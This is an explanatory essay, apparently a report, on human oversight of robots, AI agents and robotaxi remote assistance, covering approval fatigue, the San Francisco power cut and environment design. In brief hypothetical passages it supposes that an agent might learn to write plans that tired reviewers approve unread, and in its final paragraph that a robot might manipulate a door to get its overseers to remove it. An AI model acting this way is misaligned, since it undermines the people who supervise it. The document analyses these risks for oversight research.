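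The 11 novices intervened significantly earlier than the 11 people with some experience of robotics or AI and the five with a lot. The novices reacted to obvious signs, such as the robot stalling near a wall. The more experienced people knew more about how such robots behave and gave the robot more time to free itself.

Stepping in early can waste effort if the robot would have recovered anyway, but it can also save time. In earlier research by Robinson and colleagues, which involved only experts, people helped search-and-rescue robots in some situations, for instance by directing them across difficult terrain. In others, their interventions were unnecessary or made things worse.

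The tunnel experiment provides little evidence about vigilance, because the participants knew they were supposed to spot difficulties and each recording contained one. People with any level of experience might react quite differently after watching a robot drive without trouble for six hours.

### Approving what software agents do

People who supervise AI software agents face some of the same problems. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that companies rely on human oversight but build agents in ways that undermine it. An agent may produce long plans, logs and explanations faster than anyone can read them, and repeatedly stop to ask for permission. After many requests, users stop paying attention to what they approve, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue.

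A tired reviewer approves a request out of habit and might not be able to say afterwards what it was, whereas a reviewer with automation bias considers the request but gives the machine's proposal too much weight.

Mitchell and colleagues also think that using agents weakens the skills people need to check them ("oversight degrades the overseer"). For example, experienced programmers may assume that an agent will do exactly what its plan says, or that code is correct because it passes its tests. If developers then train an agent on users' approvals, it could learn to write confident, easily skimmed plans that tired people accept. Mitchell and colleagues suggest this feedback loop is possible but have not measured it.

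They reply to three objections:

- **People will adapt, as they did to search engines.** Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise while it works. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change.
- **Better explanations and logs will solve the problem.** They agree that these would help, but a tired person may not read an explanation, and a wrong one can mislead her.
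- **Better-aligned agents will not need oversight.** They answer that nobody has demonstrated this yet, and that laws and safety frameworks require oversight now.

The first reply explains why people may find it difficult to adapt, but it does not show that they will fail. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper that combines experiments, older research on automation and users' own accounts of losing concentration. Some of its evidence is preliminary, such as a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model.

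Other research on software agents is more favourable to human involvement. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites several systems in which agents performed better when people could review and steer them than when they worked alone. In one study, by Shao and colleagues, working with an agent improved results for both real and simulated users, although the simulated users needed more steps because of communication problems.

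None of these findings necessarily applies to robots. A supervisor can often see what a robot is doing, which may be easier than reading an agent's logs. But an agent can prepare a batch of changes and wait for someone to check them all before they take effect, whereas a robot cannot undo a movement that has knocked over a glass. Approval fatigue seems the problem most likely to affect both, since it depends mainly on how many requests people receive and how rarely they need to refuse one.

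### Getting a considered answer

One remedy is to design requests that people cannot answer without thinking. Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking people to record their own view before they see the machine's recommendation. A robot at the sink could ask "Which brush should I use?" instead of "May I use the stiff brush?" For decisions with serious consequences, it could also offer several options, or ask what assumption the person's approval depends on. Each of these takes the person more effort than pressing a button. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that people may dislike systems designed to reduce over-reliance, and people would probably soon switch off a household robot that demanded reasons for every choice of brush.

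One proposal is to plant known errors in a machine's output to check whether reviewers still catch them. A reviewer who misses several could take a break or switch tasks. Bainbridge warned against keeping operators alert by making the computer fail more often, because they would stop trusting it. Telling reviewers in advance that some errors are tests, and revealing each one afterwards, might prevent this loss of trust. With a robot, the planted errors would have to appear only on the screen, since a deliberately wrong movement could hurt someone.

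### Fewer and better-timed requests

A simple robot might ask for help whenever it has barely moved for 12 seconds, even when it would have freed itself or the person cannot help. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained a system to predict how much progress a robot would make alone and how much it would make with a person's help. They trained it using simulated exploration and a model of how the novices and experts in the tunnel experiment placed their points. The system bases its predictions on the robot's recent movements and a map of its surroundings.

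During training, the system lost a point if it raised an alert, nobody responded and the robot made progress anyway. It earned between 6 and 11 points if help led to progress. The scoring did not penalize the interruption itself when the help was useful, so the system could learn to interrupt someone for a very small improvement. Progress after an intervention also does not prove that the intervention caused it.

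The researchers tested the system in simulation and then with people supervising a physical robot. They report that it explored more efficiently, raised fewer unnecessary alerts, and gave novices more support without making experts perform worse. They also report a lower workload than with fixed thresholds. This is some of the most direct evidence that better timing helps people who supervise robots, although the tests covered only exploration, where progress is easy to measure.

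### Showing uncertainty

Showing the robot's uncertainty could help the supervisor decide what to check. But in an experiment by Conlon and colleagues, cited by Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, novices ignored the robot's confidence levels. The confidence levels also have to be reliable, and those stated by the models that Pathak and Krishna tested were not.

Even an accurate display helps only if someone looks at it. Bainbridge pointed out that operators will not watch a screen for a fault that almost never occurs. If a computer can detect an abnormal value, it can also sound an alarm.

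### Practice

Bainbridge recommended preserving operators' skills by letting them control the process by hand for a short period in every shift. Where that is impossible, they need a simulator. A very basic one can teach how the process behaves, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast reactions. Nobody can simulate a fault they have not thought of, so training should also cover general strategies for solving problems. She observed that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training, because they give their operators so little practice.

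Mitchell and colleagues similarly recommend that people who supervise AI agents regularly do the underlying task without AI. They also suggest scheduled breaks and rotation between tasks. Neither they nor Bainbridge tested how much practice is enough. If the robot is the better driver, the driving also gets worse while a person is in control.

### A safe state that does not depend on a quick reply

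Some failures happen too quickly for even a practiced operator to respond. Bainbridge recommended shutting a process down automatically when this is simple and cheap. An operator has time to work out what is happening if the process can safely run for several minutes, but a process that can fail within seconds and without warning needs a reliable automatic response. If nobody can provide one and a failure would be unacceptable, she thought people should not build the process.

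Many indoor robots can stop, put down what they are holding and wait, so the supervisor does not have to hurry. A robot on a road crossing or a car on a motorway must be able to reach a safe stopping place, such as the far pavement or the hard shoulder, without help. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so Auto GCAS pulls it up and away from the ground.

### When a person improves the decision

Suppose a robot makes 1,000 decisions and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer corrects 20 of these errors but also overrules 2 per cent of the 950 correct decisions, or 19. Errors fall from 50 to 49, which hardly justifies 1,000 interruptions. If the robot improves and makes only 10 errors, but the reviewer's rates stay the same, she corrects 4 errors and introduces about 20, raising the total from 10 to 26.

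If every error is equally costly, a reviewer reduces the number of errors only when

p · r > (1 − p) · f

Here p is the robot's error rate, r is the share of its errors that the overseer corrects, and f is the share of its correct decisions that she wrongly changes. The benefit must also justify her time. If she can only stop the robot, the balance may be quite different, because preventing 4 collisions could easily be worth 20 needless stops.

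A reviewer can catch more errors without introducing new ones if she knows something the robot does not. The owner of a pan may know that it is non-stick, and the user of a feeding robot knows which bite she wants. In the food-sorting test by Ren and colleagues, the robot's plans improved with help because it could ask about tastes it did not know. A remote worker who sees only the robot's blurred camera image has much less to add and may misread the image in the same way the robot does.

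Knowing how the machine tends to fail also helps. Hobbs and Li describe a 2005 chess tournament for teams of people and computers. An amateur team won with three relatively weak laptops, after practicing with its programs and learning their weaknesses. The team could compare three separate recommendations before each move. Someone supervising a robot in traffic may see only one recommendation and have a second or two to accept or reject it.

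## What happens when a few people help a large fleet?

Robotaxis are supposed to handle anything urgent by themselves and to request help from a remote worker only when the problem can wait a few seconds. Because each request is short, one worker can help many cars in turn, as long as the requests don't all come at once.

### From the car's request to the worker's advice

Motional's *Smart Choices* describes how remote agents help the American company's robotaxis. If an illegally parked vehicle blocks the lane, for example, the robotaxi stops, connects to an agent in the dispatch centre and presents several ways to proceed. The agent approves one or draws another path on a screen. Before it moves, the car checks its surroundings again, because a pedestrian may have stepped off the kerb. If the path is no longer safe, the car stays where it is and the agent helps it find another. The car also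 rejects any path over a kerb or across a parking lot.

Much of the public detail about other companies comes from US Senator Edward Markey, who wrote to seven of them in February 2026 and published their replies. Waymo told Markey that its cars sometimes request advice even when they could confidently proceed. The software sends each request to an agent with the right training, who answers within seconds. The car keeps making its own decisions while it waits, and usually settles the question before the agent answers. It can also reject the advice or delay acting on it. In one example, a cyclist was about to cross the suggested route, so the car delayed following it. Nobody watches a particular car throughout its journey. After answering, the agent returns to a common pool and may help a different car next.

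Interiano (2026) explains in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that if one of Aurora's self-driving trucks received no answer, it would carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.

All of this is remote assistance. Tesla also permits remote driving as a last resort. Its staff can take over a robotaxi moving at 2 miles per hour or less and then drive it at up to 10. Waymo has a tool that comes close to remote driving, which lets an agent prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 miles per hour with the steering at a fixed angle. As of February 2026, Waymo had used it only in training.

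A slow connection is a much bigger problem for remote driving than for remote assistance. At 35 miles per hour, a remote driver watching video that is 300 milliseconds old sees the road from almost 5 metres behind the car's current position. A remote assistant's video may be just as old, but the car can compare the assistant's advice with what its own sensors detect now.

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on the safety of self-driving cars, thinks companies overstate this distinction. His *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* lists some decisions an assistant may have to make, including whether a shape in the road is a person and whether a car can safely move after a crash. A wrong answer to either could kill someone, whether or not the assistant can steer the car.

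### Waymo's 70 agents

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that, as of 17 February, about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles that provided more than 400,000 rides a week. That is about one agent for every 43 vehicles, although some vehicles would have been parked or charging at any given moment.

About half of the agents work in the Philippines, and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. The American half includes a team that responds to collisions, talks to the police and arranges towing, so fewer than 70 people may be free to answer ordinary questions.

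The median delay in sending information one way is about 150 milliseconds for the American centres and 250 for those abroad. If an agent takes five seconds to read a request and answer it, the car waits about 5.3 seconds for help from Michigan and 5.5 for help from the Philippines. The wait therefore depends far more on how quickly the agent understands the scene than on distance.

By October 2026, the fleet had grown to about 4,000 vehicles, including about 1,200 in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Infobae's *Multas para los robotaxis que entorpezcan emergencias por más de 30 minutos* (2026). The February ratio may no longer apply. Waymo told Markey that its cars were sending fewer requests for help per mile and that it would adjust its staffing accordingly.

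### What the seven companies disclosed

The table combines findings from *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) with details from the companies' letters. A dash means that neither source gives a figure.

| Company | Can staff drive remotely? | Where staff work | Typical one-way delay | Worst-case delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | Texas, Pennsylvania | – | – |
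| May Mobility | No | Michigan | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Motional | No | Nevada | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it | – |
| Nuro | No | United States | 200 ms | – |
| Tesla | Yes, up to 10 mph | Texas, California | – | – |
| Waymo | No, apart from the 2 mph tool | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | 150 or 250 ms | – |
| Zoox | No | United States | – | 333 ms |

Markey's office cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. It found no research or federal standard that sets a limit on delay for remote assistance, and each company has in effect chosen its own.

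Working conditions and licence requirements also vary. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's take a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes. Waymo's agents in the Philippines need a Philippine driving licence and training in American road rules. The other companies require an American licence, although Motional exempts a few people who cannot get one because of a physical disability. None of the letters contains evidence on whether these differences affect how often staff give wrong answers.

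All seven companies refused to disclose how often people help their vehicles. Waymo also withheld its operating manuals, its records of individual incidents and the exact limits on what its agents may do. It argued that competitors could learn from this information, and that the number of requests is a poor measure of how well the cars drive, since the cars resolve most requests before anyone answers.

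Markey's office suspects that the companies are hiding how much their cars depend on people. Waymo is right that a raw count of requests could mislead. A car that sends ten requests an hour but resolves almost all of them itself may need less help than one that sends a single request and cannot move until someone answers. But Waymo could have published the share of requests where the answer changed what the car did, or how long cars stood still while waiting. Motional did disclose that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 but only about 6 per cent by 2026, because its cars had become better at changing lanes and avoiding objects.

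Waymo also had an outside body, TÜV SÜD, audit its remote assistance in 2025. The auditors visited a site for several days and confirmed that Waymo followed the industry's recommended practice. The audit is useful evidence about training and procedures, but not about how often the remote agents are wrong.

### When the person gives the wrong answer

Just before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car then sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered no, and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles, all with human drivers, also passed the bus illegally, but there was no crash.

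This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), which gives preliminary findings from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The car had acted correctly before it requested help, and the help caused it to make a mistake.

Markey's office wondered whether the agent lacked an American licence or had seen an outdated picture because of a slow connection. The NTSB says the agent was in Novi, Michigan, so the longer delay to the Philippines was not the cause. The car and the bus were both standing still, so a delay of a fraction of a second is also an unlikely explanation. The NTSB has not said what the agent saw or why the agent answered no.

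The companies all assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. That is plausible for a suggested path, because the car can check whether anything is in the way, but less plausible for an answer to a factual question. If the car requests help because it can't determine with confidence whether the bus's signals are active, it has little basis for rejecting a person's answer that they are not.

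Koopman describes an earlier case from January 2024, in which a Waymo car ran a red light after a remote operator gave it a wrong command. A moped rider with a green light fell and slid, apparently while reacting to the car, but there were no reports of injuries.

Remote agents can also help in an emergency. After a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, an agent in Novi called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. The child had minor injuries.

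A remote agent can't correct a car's mistake if the car doesn't request help or doesn't wait for the reply. Koopman gives the example of a Cruise robotaxi that had a pedestrian trapped underneath it. The car sent a crash alert to its operations centre but began to pull over without waiting for an answer, dragging the pedestrian along.

Waymo's problems in November 2026 may have a similar cause. The company recalled its software because cars could enter closed freeway lanes and keep driving, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. California had already barred the cars from its freeways after several entered active construction zones. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* describes another car that tried to pass a highway patrol car weaving across the lanes to hold back traffic. Neither article mentions whether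 the cars asked for help, which a car would have no reason to do if it mistook a closed lane for an open one.

### When the cars ask faster than people can answer

These figures are illustrative, since Waymo has not published the real ones. Suppose 3,000 cars each need help twice an hour, and each request takes a person 30 seconds. The 6,000 requests an hour would take 50 hours of work, enough to keep 50 people busy. With 70 people on duty, an average of 20 would be free, and hardly any car would have to wait.

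Now suppose each car requests help four times an hour. The company needs 100 people but still has 70, who can answer 8,400 of the 12,000 hourly requests, so the queue grows by 3,600 an hour. After one hour, a car that joins the queue will wait about 26 minutes. Even if the cars then return to two requests an hour, the staff can clear only 2,400 old requests an hour on top of the new ones, so the backlog lasts another hour and a half.

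The same happens if the number of requests doesn't change but each takes a minute, perhaps because the scenes are more confusing. If the number of requests and the time per request both double, the company needs 200 people.

A real queue could be shorter, because cars resolve many questions on their own while they wait. It could also grow faster, because a stopped car may block others, which then request help too. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, who studies the law of automated driving, suspects that some companies have poor systems for sorting and assigning requests, which could make delays far worse than a staff shortage alone would. He also points out that someone may have to free one car before another can move, and answering requests in the order they arrive would not ensure that cars are freed in the right order.

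The company could call in more staff, but finding 30 trained people within minutes is difficult. Waymo can transfer work between its centres, which helps if one loses its connection but not if all are busy. Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its staff are and will reduce the number of robotaxis available if necessary. In the illustration, 70 people could keep up with 2,100 cars that each requested help four times an hour, so the company would have to take 900 cars off the road early, while they could still drive away.

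InsideEVs, the site that published Hogan's article, has reported that Waymo plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027. If each car still requested help twice an hour, the fleet would keep 333 people busy. Fifty people would be enough only if each car requested help no more than about once every three hours and twenty minutes.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility company's customers in the city. Traffic lights on major roads went dark.

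Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day during a large power cut. But the cars sometimes sent requests for a human agent to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo had introduced this check as a precaution when its service was much smaller, and it had worked in smaller power cuts. This time, the cars sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up, and some cars waited in the road.

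Fortune described cars that stopped with their hazard lights blinking and others that halted in the middle of intersections, forcing drivers to swerve around them. One resident counted five Waymos crowding the intersection outside his apartment. Waymo suspended service on Saturday evening, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. It resumed service on Sunday afternoon.

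The city held a hearing on 2 March 2026. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes during the power cut. This is hard to reconcile with the roughly 1,200 that Infobae reports for the whole Bay Area ten months later, and the count may include some cars more than once. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and emergency workers moved at least two of the cars. One car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. Others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut.

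Waymo apologised at the hearing. It said the surge in requests had also delayed its responses on the hotline for emergency workers. City officials complained that one response had taken almost an hour. Both sides agreed that the company relied too much on emergency workers to move its cars. Waymo declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic, how many remote staff it had for each car, or when it would have enough capacity to respond faster.

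Koopman told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He blamed an "operational management failure", because the company could not handle so many requests at once. He thought it should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble began, and asked what would have happened in an earthquake.

Smith, writing before Waymo published its explanation, also considered that the power cut might have disrupted the wireless network, or that the cars might have rejected everything the agents suggested. Waymo's account suggests the backlog was the cause, but a longer power cut could well disable the network too. Smith also questions whether a car that pauses in a traffic lane while it waits for help should count as Level 4, which requires a car to reach a safe state without a human. He thinks Level 3 might describe it better.

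When traffic lights work, cars don't have to make the difficult decision of who goes next. When the lights failed, the cars had to make that decision thousands of times, and many requested help from the same small group of agents. If a widespread failure of the lights also overloads the agents, the two aren't independent safeguards, though they may have looked that way. If the lights fail on one day in 1,000, both would then fail together on one day in 1,000. If each failed at that rate for unrelated reasons, both would fail together about once in a million days.

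Waymo addressed the problem by sending its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections with less hesitation. Agents therefore do not have to supply this information car by car, but the change also removes some human checks, which may have caught a few mistakes. Waymo has not reported how often an agent's answer at a dark signal changed what a car did, so outsiders cannot judge how much protection those checks provided.

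### What new rules require

Under a California law passed in 2024, emergency workers must be able to reach a remote human within 30 seconds through a voice device in the car. They can have that person stop or move the car, according to CalMatters' *AB 1777* (2024). The state's detailed emergency rules took effect on 1 July 2026, six months after the power cut (Digital Policy Alert, *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations*, 2026).

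Other parts of the regulations address the problem more indirectly. Companies must now report when their vehicles become immobilised, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The state can also limit a company's fleet size to protect public safety, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The state could presumably use that power against a company with more cars than its staff can help. Texas has also tightened its rules after robotaxis blocked emergency workers, and will require licences and emergency response plans, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026).

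California's newest law, SB 1246, takes effect in July 2028. Companies will have to provide local technicians to deal with stranded cars, and may face fines if a robotaxi obstructs emergency services for more than 30 minutes. Until now they have had no duty to send anyone, according to *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* (Conklin, 2026). Remote drivers must work in the United States and hold an American licence. According to Infobae, the law distinguishes remote drivers from staff who only give advice, so this requirement would apply to Tesla's remote drivers but apparently not to Waymo's agents in the Philippines.

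An early version of the bill required one remote worker for every three vehicles. According to a California Legislature analysis, an amendment changed this to one for every five. A fleet of 3,000 cars would need 1,000 workers under the first ratio and 600 under the second. In the illustration above, 600 people could answer 24 requests per car per hour, twelve times the normal number. Reason Foundation objected in *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* that a fixed ratio ignores how often vehicles request help. A limit on waiting times would address that objection, provided it also applied during a surge. Infobae's summary of the signed law mentions no ratio, but reports that the state's motor vehicle department will set the required response times.

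### Remote operators in the home

People helping a robotaxi mostly see a public street through its cameras. Motional's agents cannot see or hear anything inside the car. Waymo's may check whether a car is occupied or needs cleaning, so the cabin is less private, but passengers are there only for the length of a ride. A household robot's operator might see a bedroom, unopened bills or a child in the bath.

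In October 2025, the robotics company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a humanoid robot for household chores. For chores NEO could not yet do by itself, 1X offered to have an employee operate it remotely, looking through its cameras. The company said owners would decide when an operator could connect, and could also put parts of the home off limits and have people blurred in the video.

These safeguards give the owner a good deal of control, but they can make the operator's job harder. An operator who sees only a blurred image may not notice someone reaching for the same hot pan as the robot. If the owner can resolve the problem by answering a question, asking them first would avoid letting a stranger look into the kitchen.

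Remote operation also takes a lot of labour. Suppose, again as an illustration, that 3,000 households each want half an hour of help a day. If the requests are spread evenly over ten hours, the company needs 150 operators. If half the requests come during the two hours around dinner, it needs 375 operators then.

A queue of household robots, by contrast, does much less harm. A company can book chores in advance, and a robot waiting for help in a home does not block an ambulance. The wait is more serious for someone who cannot get a drink without the robot. If a power cut takes out the home's internet connection, the operator cannot reach the robot, and that person needs another way to call for help.

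## How can an environment guide what a robot does?

A household robot that can't turn round doorknobs needs a remote operator's help at each one. If its owner replaces them with lever handles, the robot may never need help with a door again. People have been adapting factories, warehouses and roads to robots for decades. Floridi thinks these adaptations explain much of what robots have achieved, and Robbins thinks people should insist on them.

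### Fitting the world to the machine

In 2011, Floridi described artificial intelligence as two projects that people tend to confuse: an engineering project to get the results of intelligent behaviour by any means that works, and a cognitive science project to build something that is itself intelligent. He thought the engineering had succeeded but the cognitive science had made no progress. He therefore attributed robots' growing ease in getting around to envelopment, which means adapting environments to suit what robots can do.

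Envelopes used to come with a machine, as with the dishwasher, or stay inside a factory. In *Enveloping the World*, Floridi argues that sensors, satellites and radio tags are now spreading them everywhere. In financial markets, for example, software can trade within fractions of a second because all the relevant data are already machine-readable.

His account fits industrial robots well. An arm that picks up parts often doesn't have to search for or identify them, because engineers have programmed in their dimensions and where each one will arrive. The account fits driverless cars less well. Waymo's taxis use ordinary streets and have to interpret signs, cyclists and school buses. But they stay inside areas the company has mapped in advance, which may explain part of their success.

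### When is an opaque machine acceptable?

With many machine-learning systems, nobody can fully explain a particular output. One response is to require that systems provide explanations. Robbins objects that some systems are useful precisely because they don't work the way people do. He would use software that recognised cancerous moles better than dermatologists, even without an explanation. But he would not let software whose decisions can't be explained decide who gets a loan, because an applicant deserves reasons for a refusal.

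He accepts an opaque machine only inside a suitable envelope. To build that envelope, people need to know the machine's training data, boundaries, inputs, function and outputs.

A machine's training data affect where it will work well. A face recognition system trained only on pictures of old white men will do badly at recognizing young black women, and a buyer who knows this can test it first or restrict its use. However, an envelope cannot fix some faults. Robbins would not use police software that has learned from racially biased records, and would have its makers correct the data.

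Boundaries are the limits on the situations a robot can encounter, while inputs are the combined data from its sensors. An owner can check the floor where a robot vacuum works, but nobody could check a whole city for a robot that guides a blind person, even if both robots had the same sensors.

A machine's function is its purpose, and its outputs are everything it can do. A driverless car's function is to get from one place to another, but its outputs include every turn it can make and every speed its motor allows. A machine that can fire bullets might be acceptable if it fires only on a user's command and never leaves a bulletproof room.

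These properties can compensate for one another. Software that advises people whether to wear a jacket could safely draw on any data, because the worst it can do is give bad advice. A driverless car, by contrast, must handle an endless variety of inputs, and a wrong output can kill someone.

Robbins applies the same reasoning to Corti, the software that listens for signs of a heart attack during emergency calls. He writes that if Corti misses a heart attack, the caller is no worse off than without it. This may be too optimistic. In the flight experiment on automation bias, people with a computer's help missed far more of the events it failed to flag than people working alone did. Similarly, a call handler who relies on Corti might listen less carefully, and a list of Corti's outputs wouldn't reveal this.

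### Objections to the rule

Robbins holds that using a machine is unethical if nobody knows enough about it to build its envelope, or if the envelope would cost too much. He thinks too little is known about digital assistants, citing an Amazon Echo that recorded a couple's private conversation and sent it to one of the husband's employees. For driverless cars, he thinks the envelope would cost too much.

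Elon Musk has accused critics of autonomous cars of "killing people" by delaying a technology that would save lives. Robbins accepts that his rule would forbid Tesla's Autopilot, but replies that the rule leaves plenty of room for innovation, since spam filters, fraud detection and software for reading X-rays already work inside envelopes and can remain opaque.

This answers the worry about innovation but not the one about deaths. If cars without a complete envelope crash less often than human drivers, forbidding them leaves more people injured. Robbins grants that a robot that decides which hospital patients to treat first might likewise do less harm than human staff, but he thinks this would be nearly impossible to confirm, especially before anyone used the robot. For cars, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's comparison has since shown that people can at least measure the harm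 afterwards. The rule therefore seems more persuasive as a restriction on machines with no track record than as a permanent ban.

Another objection is that the rule would exclude general artificial intelligence, which by definition would do many tasks with unlimited inputs. In 2019, Robbins dismissed this because he didn't expect such machines in the foreseeable future. His reply is less convincing now. Whether or not anything today counts as general AI, robots that run on vision-language-action models already take open-ended instructions and camera images from any room, so his rule conflicts with machines that already exist.

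It can also be unclear what counts as the machine. A driverless car contains many programs, and one that counts passengers from a camera image may have a good envelope even if the car does not. Robbins argues that people who use the car should judge it as a whole, because they experience its turns and braking and may not know about the camera inside. The carmaker uses each program inside the car, so it should apply the rule to those programs as well.

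He also accepts that envelopment isn't enough. A machine in a good envelope may do its job badly, or it may be designed to kill. Even a well-understood machine can change a society for the worse, and he gives guns in the United States as an example.

### Wires, fences, tags and maps

Engineers have several ways to build an envelope, and each removes a different task from the robot.

A vehicle that follows a guide wire doesn't have to find its own route. An alternating current in a wire under the factory floor creates a magnetic field, which two coils beneath the vehicle detect. If the signal is stronger in the left coil, the wire is to the left, so the vehicle steers left. A vehicle can also use a light sensor to follow a painted line. In both cases the vehicle needs no map, but it can't drive around a pallet left in its path.

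A robot in a fenced cell does not need to detect people. Opening the gate triggers a switch that stops the robot, and the restart button is outside the fence so that nobody can press it from inside by mistake.

Machine-readable tags help a robot work out where it is or what is in front of it. A warehouse robot that measures distance from its wheel rotations with a 2 per cent error could be 2 metres off after 100 metres. If it reads a coded sticker on the floor every metre, the error stays within about 2 centimetres. *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2021) mentions that Amazon also helped its warehouse robots by covering skylights to reduce glare and turning air conditioning units to blow sideways. The paper also cites proposals to put barcodes on traffic signs.

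A geofence is a boundary that exists only as a list of coordinates. The robot compares its position with the list and turns back or stops at the edge. Digital maps can hold more detailed rules, such as a speed limit near a school or a ban on entering a ward at night. The operator can change a rule once and send it to the entire fleet.

Doors and lifts can enforce similar rules from outside the robot. A hospital robot might send its identity and destination to the lift's computer, which checks them against a list. The lift won't take a kitchen robot to the operating theatres. The robot's own map may contain the same rule, but the lift still enforces it when the map is out of date or the robot's software has a fault. A geofence doesn't protect against these failures, because it works only if the robot follows it.

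### Keeping a safe distance without a fence

A fence keeps people away from a robot even when it is standing still. Speed and separation monitoring replaces the fence with a distance that depends on how fast the robot is moving. Sensors track the nearest person, and the robot slows down or stops before they can reach it. The smallest permitted distance is

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

S_h is how far the person could walk before the robot stops. S_r is how far the robot moves before it starts to brake, and S_s is how far it moves while braking. C allows for a part of the body that gets past the sensor undetected, such as an arm stretched out above a scanner near the floor. Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

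The formula comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, incorporates it. If nothing measures how fast the person is walking, the engineer assumes 1.6 metres a second.

Suppose a robot arm moves towards someone at 1 metre a second, takes 0.1 seconds to react and needs another 0.4 seconds to stop. In those 0.5 seconds the person could walk 0.8 metres. The arm moves 0.1 metres before braking and 0.2 metres while braking steadily. With 0.85 metres for an outstretched arm and 0.1 and 0.05 metres for the measurement errors, the distance is

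0.8 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.85 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 2.1 metres.

At a quarter of the speed and with the same braking, the arm stops in 0.1 seconds, and the required distance falls to about 1.36 metres. The robot could work at full speed when nobody is within 2.1 metres, slow down as someone comes closer, and stop if they come within 1.36 metres. One metre of that distance is an allowance for reach and measurement errors, so slowing down further would shorten it very little, and a sensor that could detect the person's hands would shorten it more.

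### Choosing the change that alters the plan

Fences and safe distances restrict a robot whatever it is trying to do. A designer can also leave all the options open and make one of them less attractive. Zhang, Chen and Parkes, in *A General Approach to Environment Design with One Agent*, gave this idea a general mathematical form in 2009. They consider someone who can't redesign a robot but can make limited changes to its surroundings. In simplified notation, the designer looks for

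the change Δ that maximises G(x, Δ)

where x is the plan the robot itself considers best after the change, and G is the value of the result to the designer, including the cost of making the change. If the robot considers several plans equally good, the designer assumes that it will pick the least desirable one.

Suppose a hospital robot delivers clean sheets by whichever route takes the fewest steps. The route through a ward takes 6 steps and the service corridor takes 8, so the robot goes through the ward, past patients who would rather not have a camera near them. The hospital then fits a door that opens slowly, which raises the ward route to 10 steps, and the robot takes the corridor instead. It needs no concept of privacy, because it only compares 10 with 8. If the door had raised the ward route to exactly 8 steps, the two routes would be equally good, and the robot might still go through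 the ward.

Whether the door is worthwhile depends on its cost. Suppose the hospital would accept 5 extra steps per trip to keep the robot out of the ward. The corridor adds only 2, so the hospital gains the equivalent of 3 steps per trip. If the door costs the equivalent of 600 steps, the hospital recovers that cost after 200 trips, or ten days at 20 trips a day. This calculation leaves out any delay to nurses.

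A locked door would guarantee privacy, but if a trolley blocked the corridor, the robot could not deliver anything. The slow door would still let the robot through in 10 steps.

The robot may also have preferences that the hospital doesn't know about. If the corridor slopes, the robot's software might add 3 steps for the extra battery use, so the corridor counts as 11 and the robot keeps going through the ward. In Zhang and colleagues' method, the designer guesses the robot's preferences, tries a change that would work if the guess were right, and watches. If the robot doesn't respond as predicted, the designer discards every guess that doesn't fit its behaviour and tries again. Here the hospital would learn that the corridor counts as at least 10 steps, and might try a slower door.

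If the number of possible sets of preferences is finite, the method needs at most that number of rounds plus

log₂((G_max − G_min) / κ), rounded up.

G_max and G_min are the highest and lowest possible values of the result, and κ is how far from the best achievable result the designer is willing to end up. With 10 possible sets of preferences, values between 0 and 16, and a κ of 1, the hospital would need at most 14 rounds.

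The method assumes that the robot notices every relevant change. If a real robot's map still listed the ward route as 6 steps, the robot would keep taking that route and waiting at the slow door until someone updated the map. Zhang and colleagues also assume that the robot doesn't try to influence future changes. They acknowledge that a robot with more foresight might do so, for example by using the slow door anyway to get the hospital to remove it.

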